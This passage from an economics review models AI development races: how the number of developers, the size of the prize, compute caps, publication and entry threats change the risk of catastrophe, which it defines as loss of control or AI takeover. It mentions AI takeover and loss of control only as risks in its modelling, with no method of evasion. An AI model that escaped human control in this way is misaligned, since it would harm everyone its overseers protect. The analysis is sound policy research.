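| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
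| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two when skill matters little, whatever the teams know about abilities. When skill matters more, extra teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own ability, because then only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team rarely beats four others. If abilities are public, the leader takes such risks when the runner-up is close behind, and a larger field makes a close runner-up more likely.

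AI developers publish scores for the models they release but can keep unreleased models secret, so the frontier in late 2026 probably falls between the last two rows. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms, but they keep racing. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that this is because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it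 took part, so it may as well try to win.

A simplified example reproduces this pattern. Suppose the industry would take a year, on average, to reach AGI if it spent all its resources on speed. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of its own resources that the winning firm spent on speed. The winner earns $1 trillion if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe costs every firm $1 trillion. Firms discount the future at 10% a year.

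| Number of firms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that AGI brings catastrophe | 14.5% | 22.1% | 25.0% | 27.3% |
| Each firm's expected gain when AGI arrives | $710bn | $169bn | $0 | −$128bn |
| Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double | 11.6% | 21.4% | 25.0% | 27.8% |

With five firms in the race, each would prefer that nobody ever built AGI. But if one firm dropped out and the others carried on as before, its expected loss when AGI arrived would grow from $128 billion to $273 billion, because it would give up its chance of winning the prize but still be exposed to the catastrophe.

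The last row shows why extra resources can help or harm. With only one or two firms, each wants AGI to arrive, so it spends some of its resources on speed just to shorten the wait. Doubling the firms' resources shortens the wait anyway, so they can put a larger share into safety. With five firms, each would rather delay AGI, which is partly why it holds back on speed. When all five have more resources, holding back delays AGI by less, so they hold back less.

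Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at their critical number of firms. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the chance of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than this number and raise it when there are more. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among a few firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

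The model has remedies besides consolidation. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its rivals slow down too. A public project that put safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious.

### When any developer can trigger the catastrophe

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the three economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. It compares AI with the first atomic bombs, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere, though nobody knew for certain whether an explosion could do this. If explosions above a certain size could, the outcome would depend only on the largest bomb, so more bombs of the same size would add no danger.

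In his model, each of N developers chooses how much risk, x, to accept. If the highest x exceeds a threshold that nobody knows, a catastrophe strikes them all. Otherwise they compete for a prize, and each developer's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of all developers' x^α. When α is large, a small technical advantage usually decides the contest. Winning is worth π, surviving without winning is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1, so π is the size of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe.

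A developer that is more careful than its riskiest rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, therefore, all developers accept the same risk. To see how much, suppose that one of them raises its x by 1%. Its chance of winning, which was 1/N, rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points. Everyone's chance of survival falls by ε percent, where ε depends on how dangerous the technology is at that point. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1 plus the π/N that it could expect from the contest. It has no reason to go further if

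πα(N − 1)/N² ≤ ε(1 + π/N).

Dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives

α × (N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε.

The fraction on the left measures how strongly competition pulls developers towards recklessness. A lone developer has no rivals, so the pull is zero and the developer takes no risk. For larger numbers of developers, the table gives the pull and, in brackets, the chance of catastrophe when α is 3 and danger rises in proportion to x.

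| Prize relative to loss | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π = 0.1 | 0.024 (7%) | 0.022 (6%) | 0.016 (4%) |
| π = 1 | 0.167 (33%) | 0.167 (33%) | 0.133 (29%) |
| π = 10 | 0.417 (56%) | 0.513 (61%) | 0.533 (62%) |

When the prize is small, recklessness is greatest with two developers, and each further rival makes the race safer. When the prize equals the loss, two and three developers are equally reckless. When the prize is ten times the loss, the pull towards recklessness rises to 0.536 with four developers, then slowly falls as more join. The peak is close to N = 1 + √(1 + π), where N is the number of developers and π is the prize divided by the loss. If the prize were a hundred times the loss, the pull would be strongest with eleven developers.

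A race can be dangerous even when the prize is small. If α is 30 instead of 3, two developers run a 42% chance of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of what they could lose. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Everyone taking the greatest possible risk can also be an equilibrium, because a developer gains nothing by holding back if all its rivals are taking that risk.

Polborn shows that the developer with the largest π sets the level of risk for all the others, because they have to match it. If two developers with π = 0.1 run a 7% chance of catastrophe, adding a third with π = 1 raises it to 33%, whereas adding a third with π = 0.1 would lower it. The effect of a merger or exit could therefore depend more on which developer it removes than on how many remain.

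### Why the models disagree

In Polborn's model, adding rivals reduces both what a developer gains by taking risks and what it stands to lose in a catastrophe. Going from two developers to five cuts the gain by 36%, because a small advantage is less likely to beat four opponents than one. The loss is 1 + π/N, where 1 is the harm of the catastrophe itself, π is the value of the prize and N is the number of developers. If π is 0.1, the loss falls by only 3%, because nearly all of it is the harm of the catastrophe, which doesn't shrink as developers are added. The gain falls by more than the loss, so developers take fewer risks and the race becomes safer. If π is 10, most of the loss is the developer's chance at the prize, and the loss halves. Because it falls by more than the gain, developers take more risks and the race becomes more dangerous.

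The size of the prize explains only part of the disagreement. Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs can be put on the same scale by setting π = e/(1 − e), where e is enmity, so the enmity of 0.5 in the first table corresponds to π = 1. With π = 1, five developers are safer than two in Polborn's model, but five teams are more dangerous than two in most of the first table.

The remaining difference is who can cause the catastrophe. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner can, so a team with four equal rivals bears the extra risk from cutting safety only one time in five. Its expected loss from cutting safety therefore shrinks in proportion to the number of teams, however small the prize is. In the simplified AGI example, too, only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and the danger rises with every extra firm.

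This assumption suits a catastrophe that could come only from the first system to pass some level of capability. Polborn's assumption suits a catastrophe that any frontier system could cause, including one built by a developer that is behind in the race. But because his model applies a common threshold to all systems, several equally risky systems are no more dangerous than one. If systems fail independently, each extra developer also adds another chance of failure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) shows that total risk can then rise even if each developer slows down.

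Polborn considers π below 1 a mild assumption, because a player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe, and almost everyone would refuse. That seems right for an executive who is thinking about human extinction, but it is less convincing for investors who think only about money. If a company would be worth $100 billion after losing the race and $1.1 trillion after winning it, the prize is $1 trillion and the company has only $100 billion to lose, so its π is 10.

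A merger that reduces the frontier from three equal developers to two could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. In the table, the chance of catastrophe falls from 61% to 56% with π = 10 and rises from 6% to 7% with π = 0.1. Both changes are small compared with the effect of the prize itself. Going from two developers to one lowers the risk in all of these models, but how much depends on whether the developer loses anything by waiting. Although neither lone developer counts the loss to the rest of humanity, Polborn's takes no risk because it loses nothing by being cautious, while the one in the AGI example accepts a 14.5% chance of catastrophe to reach the prize sooner.

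### Can the danger itself stop a race?

In models of *strategic preemption*, a developer may not slow down even when catastrophe looks likely or severe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. In this region, the size of the catastrophe does not affect whether a firm waits, because being second looks even worse than being first. By contrast, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that two firms may restrain themselves when the hazard is high. Danger can deter a developer only if its own restraint lowers the risk, which depends on whether it expects its rivals to hold back too.

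Rivals may also delay release because each wants another to go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system now or test it and release it later. Releasing the system shows whether it is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The firm that releases first gets a larger market share.

If private testing is reliable, the firms learn little from an early release, but both may still release early to gain market share when a joint owner would have waited. If testing is unreliable and the two systems are very similar, a rival's release is the best available test of a firm's own system. Each firm would then prefer the other to release first, so perhaps only one will release early, or neither will, even where a joint owner would release both systems at once to learn from them.

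Choi and colleagues find that as the probability that a system is unsafe rises, competing firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little, compared with a joint owner. When they release too little, a merger could bring releases forward. That would be bad for the public if an unsafe system could do great harm, because in the model it is then usually best for neither firm to release early. At the highest levels of risk, nobody releases early, with or without a merger. The model assumes that firms can undo a bad release, so it is less informative about a catastrophe that they couldn't undo.

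### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, and tied players split the prize.

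A player who won or tied might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize and could expect about 99 units after allowing for the risk. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect about 7. With the 10% maximum, each could expect about 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe. So only in the riskier groups could players expect to earn less by both always choosing Unsafe than by both always choosing Safe.

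The results contradicted the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People were not clearly more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players followed their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that one developer's credible caution could slow the others, but doesn't prove it. Each choice depended on the whole history of the game, so one player's Unsafe move may not have caused the other's.

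The evidence on the effect of falling behind, the subject of the paper's title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when players' first-round choices were left out of the analysis. After a round in which only one player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead made that player, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

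In the Zurich experiment on innovation, stronger competition led laggards to invest less. This is compatible with the result of the online game, because catching up cost the Zurich players money, while in the online game it earned players extra money that they only risked losing later. An AI developer that is behind and short of funds may cut back on expensive research and still gamble on a rushed release. Rose's finding that less profitable small airlines had more accidents is consistent with this. But unlike people playing an online game for small sums, companies have boards, regulators and reputations to consider.

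The experiment also can't show whether more rivals make a race less safe. Every player had exactly one rival, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Researchers could test Polborn's prediction by running the game with groups of two, three and five, and letting one player's setback wipe out everyone's winnings. They would also need to vary the size of the prize, because the predicted effect of extra rivals reverses depending on that size.

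## How large could the effect of the number of developers be?

Race models can show whether an extra developer would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, but the size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured. In Gan's model, using a set of plausible numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if three developers race, 53% if two do, and 6% if all of them keep to the pace that is best for them jointly. In Polborn's model, going from three equal developers to two changed the risk by only a few percentage points.

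### How the model works

The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can do machine-learning engineering by itself and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months regardless of its choices. Better models speed up research, so by the end of the period the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. A developer that puts 50% of its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety reaches the end of the period in 18 months, and makes the second half of the progress in the last three months.

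Catastrophe here means losing control of AI or a failure on that scale. Part of the danger comes from using a powerful model and grows with every month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge reduces both parts. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability by 64%. A slower developer therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but it also spends longer at that level.

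Gan calls the net benefit of going slower the value of a month, V. V is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When three developers race, V is 8.3% a month. If all three took one month longer, H would fall from 1.39 to 1.30, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

Developers give up that reduction because they are competing for commercial leadership. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08, so a developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time instead of a third. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them.

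Suppose there are N developers, each responsible for 1/N of the danger. If one of them takes a month longer, the hazard falls by V/N. The delay costs the developer r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost chances of winning, where κ measures how much a lead matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two costs together. Multiplying by N gives

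V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan sets r at 0.25% and κ at 7.5% a month. The prize is worth three times what a surviving company has without it, so π = 3/(3 + N). The threshold on the right-hand side is then:

- for two developers, 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 3/5 = 5.0% a month
- for three, 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6 = 8.3% a month
- for four, 4 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7 = 10.6% a month

In the model, V rises as research speeds up, so a higher threshold means a faster race.

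| | Common rule | Two developers | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold per month | 0.25% | 5.0% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.06% | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Length of takeoff | 69 months | 28 months | 18 months | 15 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 6% | 53% | 75% | 81% |

The common rule sets a single research share, binding on every developer, that maximises their joint profit. Research would continue even though that share is only 0.06% of computing power, because computing power would double more than 11 times in 69 months. By the end, 0.06% of it would be over three times what a racing developer used for research at the start.

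### Why a single developer matches the common rule

With one developer, the second term of the threshold disappears and the first is r. The common rule has the same threshold. If all developers arrive together, nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the industry as a whole counts all the danger to its members. So a monopolist would also choose 0.06% and run a 6% risk. On these figures, going from two developers to one lowers the risk by 47 percentage points, more than twice as much as going from three to two.

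This match follows from how Gan sets up the model, so it isn't evidence that real monopolists are patient. The model's single developer has no managers with aims of their own, expects no rescue, and doesn't need revenue while it waits. If it could delay by at most a year, perhaps because its investors wouldn't accept a longer delay, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47%.

It also has no foreign rival. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds one. If domestic developers held research at 0.06%, the foreign developer would overtake them after about 14 months. With this rival included, worldwide risk is lowest when the domestic share is 2.5%. The risk is then 57%, and more than half of it comes from the foreign developer. A merger of all the American developers would presumably face the same problem. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland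 (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

### Changing the assumptions

The 75% is an input that Gan takes, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Both figures are the group's judgments about a scenario, and Gan uses them as illustrative targets without claiming to estimate the real risk. He then chooses κ so that three racing developers put 50% of their computing power into research. The model adds the comparison with other numbers of developers and other rules.

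That comparison depends a good deal on κ, which measures how much a lead is worth. If κ were half as large, three developers would put only 8% into research and the risk would be 49%, slightly lower than with two developers in the main case. Nobody knows κ to within a factor of two, so this uncertainty matters as much as whether there are two developers or three.

The effect also depends on the assumed danger. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 4%, and the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though these aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, so they should be lower than estimates that are. His calibration no longer works if the assumed risk is below about 12%, because developers would then put more than half their computing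 power into research even with no prize for speed.

The length of the takeoff affects the results less. With κ held constant and full-speed takeoffs lasting 9 to 36 months, three racing developers run a risk of 66–79%, which the common rule lowers to 4–10%.

Another assumption concerns how danger adds up. In the main version, three developers at a given pace are together exactly as dangerous as one. This isolates the effect on incentives, but it is a poor description of a catastrophe that any one system could start by itself. In Gan's alternative, each developer adds a fixed amount of danger, equal to a third of the three-developer total. The threshold becomes

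3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

The second term, which comes from the contest for the prize, is 6.8% a month for two developers, 7.5% for three, 7.2% for four and 6.8% for five. It peaks at three because a developer with many rivals has a small chance of winning the prize, so most of what it would lose in a catastrophe is the value it has without winning. The approximate figures in the table below are interpolations between results that Gan reports.

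| Danger fixed per developer | One developer | Two | Three | Four | Five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold per month | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
| Computing power spent on capability research | 0.3% | about 34% | 50% | about 44% | about 34% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 4% | about 56% | 75% | about 83% | about 87% |

Five developers now go no faster than two, but the risk is much higher because there are more systems that could fail. Going from three developers to two still lowers the risk by about 19 percentage points. Roughly 15 of those come from having one fewer system that could fail, and only about 4 from a slower pace. The size of the effect is therefore fairly similar in the two versions, but its cause is different.

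Both versions fit a developer's exit more obviously than a merger, because they give each developer the same computing power regardless of how many developers there are, whereas a merged developer would also have its partner's chips. In the model this makes no difference, because the merged developer would halve the share of its computing power that goes to research and finish on the same date. A real company that had paid for the extra chips might prefer to use them for research.

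### Safety effort stays at 5%

Every developer in the game spends 5% of its computing power on safety, whether it has no rivals or four, so the model can't show whether consolidation would raise or lower spending on safety research. The only safety investment its developers choose is delay. Under the common rule, risk falls because the same 5% produces knowledge for 69 months instead of 18.

Gan has to fix the safety share because his developers care only about what they are worth at the end of the takeoff, not about revenue from customers along the way. If they could choose the share, they would move computing power from customers to safety research without losing anything they value. Real developers do safety research partly at the expense of sales, and the model leaves out how market power affects that trade-off.

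The model can show what happens if somebody else sets the safety share. Gan imposes higher shares on all three developers:

| Imposed safety share | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability research when three developers race | 50% | 59% | 75% |
| Chance of catastrophe when they race | 75% | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 5.0% | 4.1% |

Multiplying safety research by five lowers the risk of the race by 21 percentage points, about as much as removing one of the three developers. The reduction would be larger if the developers didn't respond by speeding up. They do so because a month's delay removes less danger when more is known about safety. Gan's figures imply that the risk would be about 46% if they had all stayed at 50% capability research, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit.

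The offset is probably smaller in reality. At a 25% safety share, the racing developers put the other 75% into capability research and serve no customers, which companies that depend on sales and outside investment could hardly do. (The same problem applies to the four developers that spend 95% on research in the first table.) But the direction seems right, since a company that feels safer has less reason to wait.

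A second rule could block the offset. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use, for example, at least 25% of their computing power for safety and at least 70% to serve outside customers, which would leave at most 5% for capability research. In Gan's model, a 5% limit on research lowers the risk to 40% even if safety keeps its original share.

### Slowing down without a merger

People who favor consolidation because a monopolist would hurry less could ask for a limit on capability research instead. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting such research to 15% of a company's computing power, with independent auditors verifying how that power is used. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they think is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. In Gan's model,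 the risk with three developers under a 15% cap would be about 58%, not far above the 53% for a race between two.

The cap has to bind every developer. If one developer alone cut its research to 0.06%, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall to 57%, mostly because a third of the industry had almost stopped. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last either, since each would gain by speeding up again. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He committed Anthropic on its own to giving outside evaluators continuing access, but left limits on speed to coordination between companies. He noted that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. So competition law could hinder the agreement as well as the merger.

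Publishing research would also remove the incentive to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would always work from the same knowledge. No developer could get ahead, so speed would no longer improve its chance of winning the prize. Each developer's research would also move the whole industry forward, so each would weigh all the danger its research added against the benefit of finishing sooner. Gan proves that the threshold then falls to r for any number of developers, so three or ten separate companies would proceed at the monopolist's pace.

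In practice, publication would fall short of this. A developer that published after six months would keep a six-month lead, and any research it kept private would give it a reason to speed up again. Foreign developers, which Gan leaves out of this result, would read the findings too. The only danger in his model is loss of control, so it also leaves out criminals who might use published methods. Publication therefore seems more useful for showing why developers race than as a replacement for a limit on research. Publishing only safety findings would have a different effect, since developers would still compete for a lead in capability.

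### What the White House accord leaves out

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia) agreed on safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that they work, appoint an outside auditor, and create an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The omission of speed was probably deliberate, because Trump had rejected a slowdown about two weeks earlier, two days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI asked the industry for one, as Stanciuc (2026) reported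 in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead. Its audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but even if they raised every developer's safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk in his main case would still be 53.6%. The model doesn't cover how well the audits work, and an auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company to pause. The accord allows for turning its commitments into law later, which would make the controls and audits compulsory but still leave each company free to choose its pace.

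## Can the threat of entry keep a dominant developer careful?

The race models include only developers that are already competing. A company outside the market might also restrain a dominant developer, if it could enter whenever that developer charged high prices or became careless. In the early 1980s, William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig built a theory of monopoly on this idea.

### A single seller that earns no rent

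Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, calls a market contestable if firms can enter freely and leave without cost. Entry can be expensive and still be free in this sense, as long as a newcomer can produce as efficiently as the existing firm, buyers think its product is as good, and it can judge its prospects by the existing firm's current prices. Exit is costless if the newcomer can recover whatever it spent on entering. In a contestable market, any rent attracts what Baumol calls hit-and-run entry, in which a newcomer undercuts the existing firm, collects a profit and leaves before prices change.

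The monopolist in the first example charged $8, sold 800 million customer-months a year and earned $1.8 billion of rent. Suppose an entrant could rent an equally good model for $3 billion a year, and the monopolist needed three months to cut its price. An entrant charging just under $8 would take in about $1.6 billion in those three months, spend $400 million on serving customers and $750 million on the model, and leave with a profit of about $450 million. The monopolist can prevent this only by charging $5, the price at which it breaks even.

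Baumol adds that a contestable monopoly has no room for waste or managerial slack, because any unnecessary cost would let an entrant undercut it. He offered contestability as a benchmark and thought real markets rarely, if ever, meet it fully.

The result is fragile because it depends on the entrant having low sunk costs and the monopolist being slow to cut its price. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back when it leaves. If the entrant has to sink $500 million into advertising and adapting the model to its customers, the three-month raid loses $50 million, so the entrant stays out and the monopolist goes on charging $8. If the monopolist could cut its price within a week, the raid would earn only about $35 million before sunk costs, so a sunk cost of about $35 million would be enough to keep the entrant out.

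*Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition* (Stiglitz 1987) considers the extreme case of this argument, in which the monopolist responds to entry immediately and the price falls to marginal cost. The entrant then earns nothing and loses its sunk cost, however small, so nobody enters and the monopolist charges the full monopoly price. The threat of entry is therefore weaker when newcomers expect fiercer competition after they enter. Stiglitz thought the theory especially unsuited to industries with rapid technological change, because firms can rarely recover what they spend on research.

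### What airlines did when Southwest came near

Airlines seemed a promising case because an airline can sell its planes or fly them somewhere else. Goolsbee and Syverson (2005), in *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied 704 American routes that Southwest, a low-cost airline, threatened to enter between 1993 and 2004. They counted a route as threatened once Southwest served both airports but didn't yet fly between them. Southwest then had an 18.5% chance per quarter of starting the route, about 70 times the chance on other routes.

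The established airlines' fares on these routes were 17% below their level two to three years earlier by the time the threat began. They were 24% lower where the threat lasted at least three quarters without entry, and ended up 29% lower after Southwest entered. More than half of the total fall therefore came before Southwest began flying the route. But on a perfectly contestable route, fares would already have been at cost, and neither the threat nor the entry would have changed them.

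Newer data suggest a weaker effect. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (Lawford, 2025) found that between 1999 and 2022 airlines cut fares by 6–8% when Southwest threatened to enter a route and by 16–18% after it entered. The cuts under threat were not statistically significant in a stricter test. Airlines responded more clearly by adding 10–40% more seats before Southwest arrived. Lawford also describes Gayle and Wu's study of 2007 fares, in which one more airline on a route lowered fares by 4.5% and one more potential entrant lowered them by 1%. On those figures, four or five potential entrants lower fares about as much as one actual competitor.

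The threat of entry has a less certain effect on quality. In *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon found that established airlines became less punctual when Southwest entered a route, and even when it only threatened to. According to Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013), the share of flights more than 15 minutes late rose from 18% to about 21%, and average travel times began to increase about a year before Southwest started service.

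Prince and Simon give two possible explanations for the decline in punctuality. Airlines may have cut costs to prepare for a price war. Or, because Southwest was very punctual, they may have stopped competing on punctuality and tried to differentiate themselves, like the firms in Shaked and Sutton's model. A working-paper version of the study fits the second explanation, since it found no notable response to Continental, an airline of average punctuality. But the final version found the decline only when the newcomer was a low-cost airline, which fits the price-war explanation.

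By contrast, two studies of actual entry found that it improved airlines' service. Smith School of Business' *The Quality Hit From Cartels and Monopolies* describes work by Gil and Kim on seven large airlines in 7,762 markets. When low-cost or newly merged airlines entered, the established ones offered more flights and had fewer delays and cancellations. In *Competition and Quality*, Fang, Wang and Yang (2020) found that Chinese airlines flying from Beijing became more punctual once high-speed trains competed with them. The threat of entry lowers prices more predictably than it raises quality, even for punctuality, which every passenger can check.

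### What would an entrant at the AI frontier lose?

For AI, the size of the threat depends on how much of an entrant's spending is sunk.

| What the entrant pays for | Can it get the money back? |
| --- | --- |
| Training a model | Hardly any of it, since a model that doesn't sell is soon out of date |
| Building data centres | Partly, by selling or renting them out, but at a poor price if demand for AI has fallen |
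| Renting computing power | It can stop paying, unless it signed a long contract |
| Hiring researchers | It can't recover past salaries, but a rival may pay to take over the team |

Korinek and Vipra describe a precedent for the last row. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid $650 million in a licensing deal. Deals like this encourage entry by reducing what investors lose when an entrant fails, but they also remove the entrant as a competitor.

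xAI rose into the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as an illustration of how contestable the market was for anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum." Baumol's condition is stricter, because the entrant must also be able to recover that sum. xAI's success suggests that a very rich founder will risk a large loss, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary investors would do the same whenever a monopolist raised its prices.

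A dominant developer may also control what an entrant needs. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four such chokepoints: computing power, data, access to existing models, and the products through which customers find AI. An entrant poses little threat to a dominant developer if it rents its chips from that developer.

Open-weight models make entry cheaper because somebody else has already paid for the training. A company that downloads one, rents chips and sells access to the model is almost a hit-and-run entrant. Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026 (tokens are the small pieces of text that models handle). In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put that at twice the volume OpenAI handled for outside software developers at the end of March. They also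 describe fears that cheap open models will destroy the leading developers' margins.

In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60% of the price. Open models lagged closed ones by about four months in becoming able to do tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, so they put little pressure on the price of a dominant developer's newest abilities. Competition from open models also depends on some developer continuing to give them away. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta's first Llama model was clearly below the frontier, and that releasing it openly was the only way for Meta to be a relevant player. A developer in that position might stop releasing its models openly once it caught up.

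Distillation reduces the cost of entry. An entrant asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which can be much cheaper than working out how to produce them. The entrant chooses which answers to copy, so it could leave out the refusals. A dominant developer can make distillation harder by restricting access, or prevent it by keeping its best model for internal use, which also stops outsiders from testing it.

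Entrants also need customers who switch before the dominant developer reacts. Many consumers already use two assistants, but businesses find it harder to switch. The dominant developer can also react very quickly. In 2024, OpenAI released an update within a week of losing first place on a popular leaderboard to Google DeepMind. A company that hosts open models on rented chips can win some business in a week, but an entrant that trains its own model could not earn nearly enough in that time to pay for the training run.

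### What does the threat punish?

Potential entry can make a dominant developer correct faults that its customers notice. Suppose a customer values the developer's model at $20 a month and pays $8, for a net benefit of $12. A fault then reduces that benefit to $7. If he has no alternative, he stays. If he could get an older open model worth $12 to him for $2, his net benefit from that model would be $10, so he would switch, though he would have stayed without the fault. A fault that he can't see, or that endangers only strangers, doesn't affect his choice, whether or not he has an alternative.

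Potential rivals, like actual ones, can make a developer drop safeguards for third parties. In the earlier example, those safeguards made up 50 cents of the $2 cost of serving each customer. To an entrant, they are an unnecessary cost of the kind that the threat of entry eliminates in Baumol's theory. If the monopolist charges the break-even price of $5, an entrant that omits the safeguards and charges slightly less can earn about $125 million in three months. A sunk cost of entry above that amount would deter the entrant and let the monopolist keep the safeguards, but the monopolist could instead use its protection from entry to raise its price.

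The threat of entry may also lead a dominant developer to release models sooner. Suppose a new model would earn the developer an extra $150 million a month until somebody matched it. If followers working independently will match it four months from now, releasing it today earns $600 million, while testing it for three more months first earns $150 million. If followers can catch up only by copying the released model, the four months begin at release, and the developer still earns $600 million after testing, three months later. Independent followers therefore give the developer a stronger reason to shorten testing than imitators do, even if both charge the same price.

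A secure monopolist can hold back a product. Corrigan recounts that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, invented the answering machine and the speakerphone but chose not to release them because they might undermine its business. He argues that potential rivals would have given it more reason to sell them. This is a good argument for contestability for products like the answering machine, but a monopolist's reluctance to release an AI system with dangerous faults could be very beneficial, even if its only motive was to protect existing sales.

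### A newcomer that can be less careful

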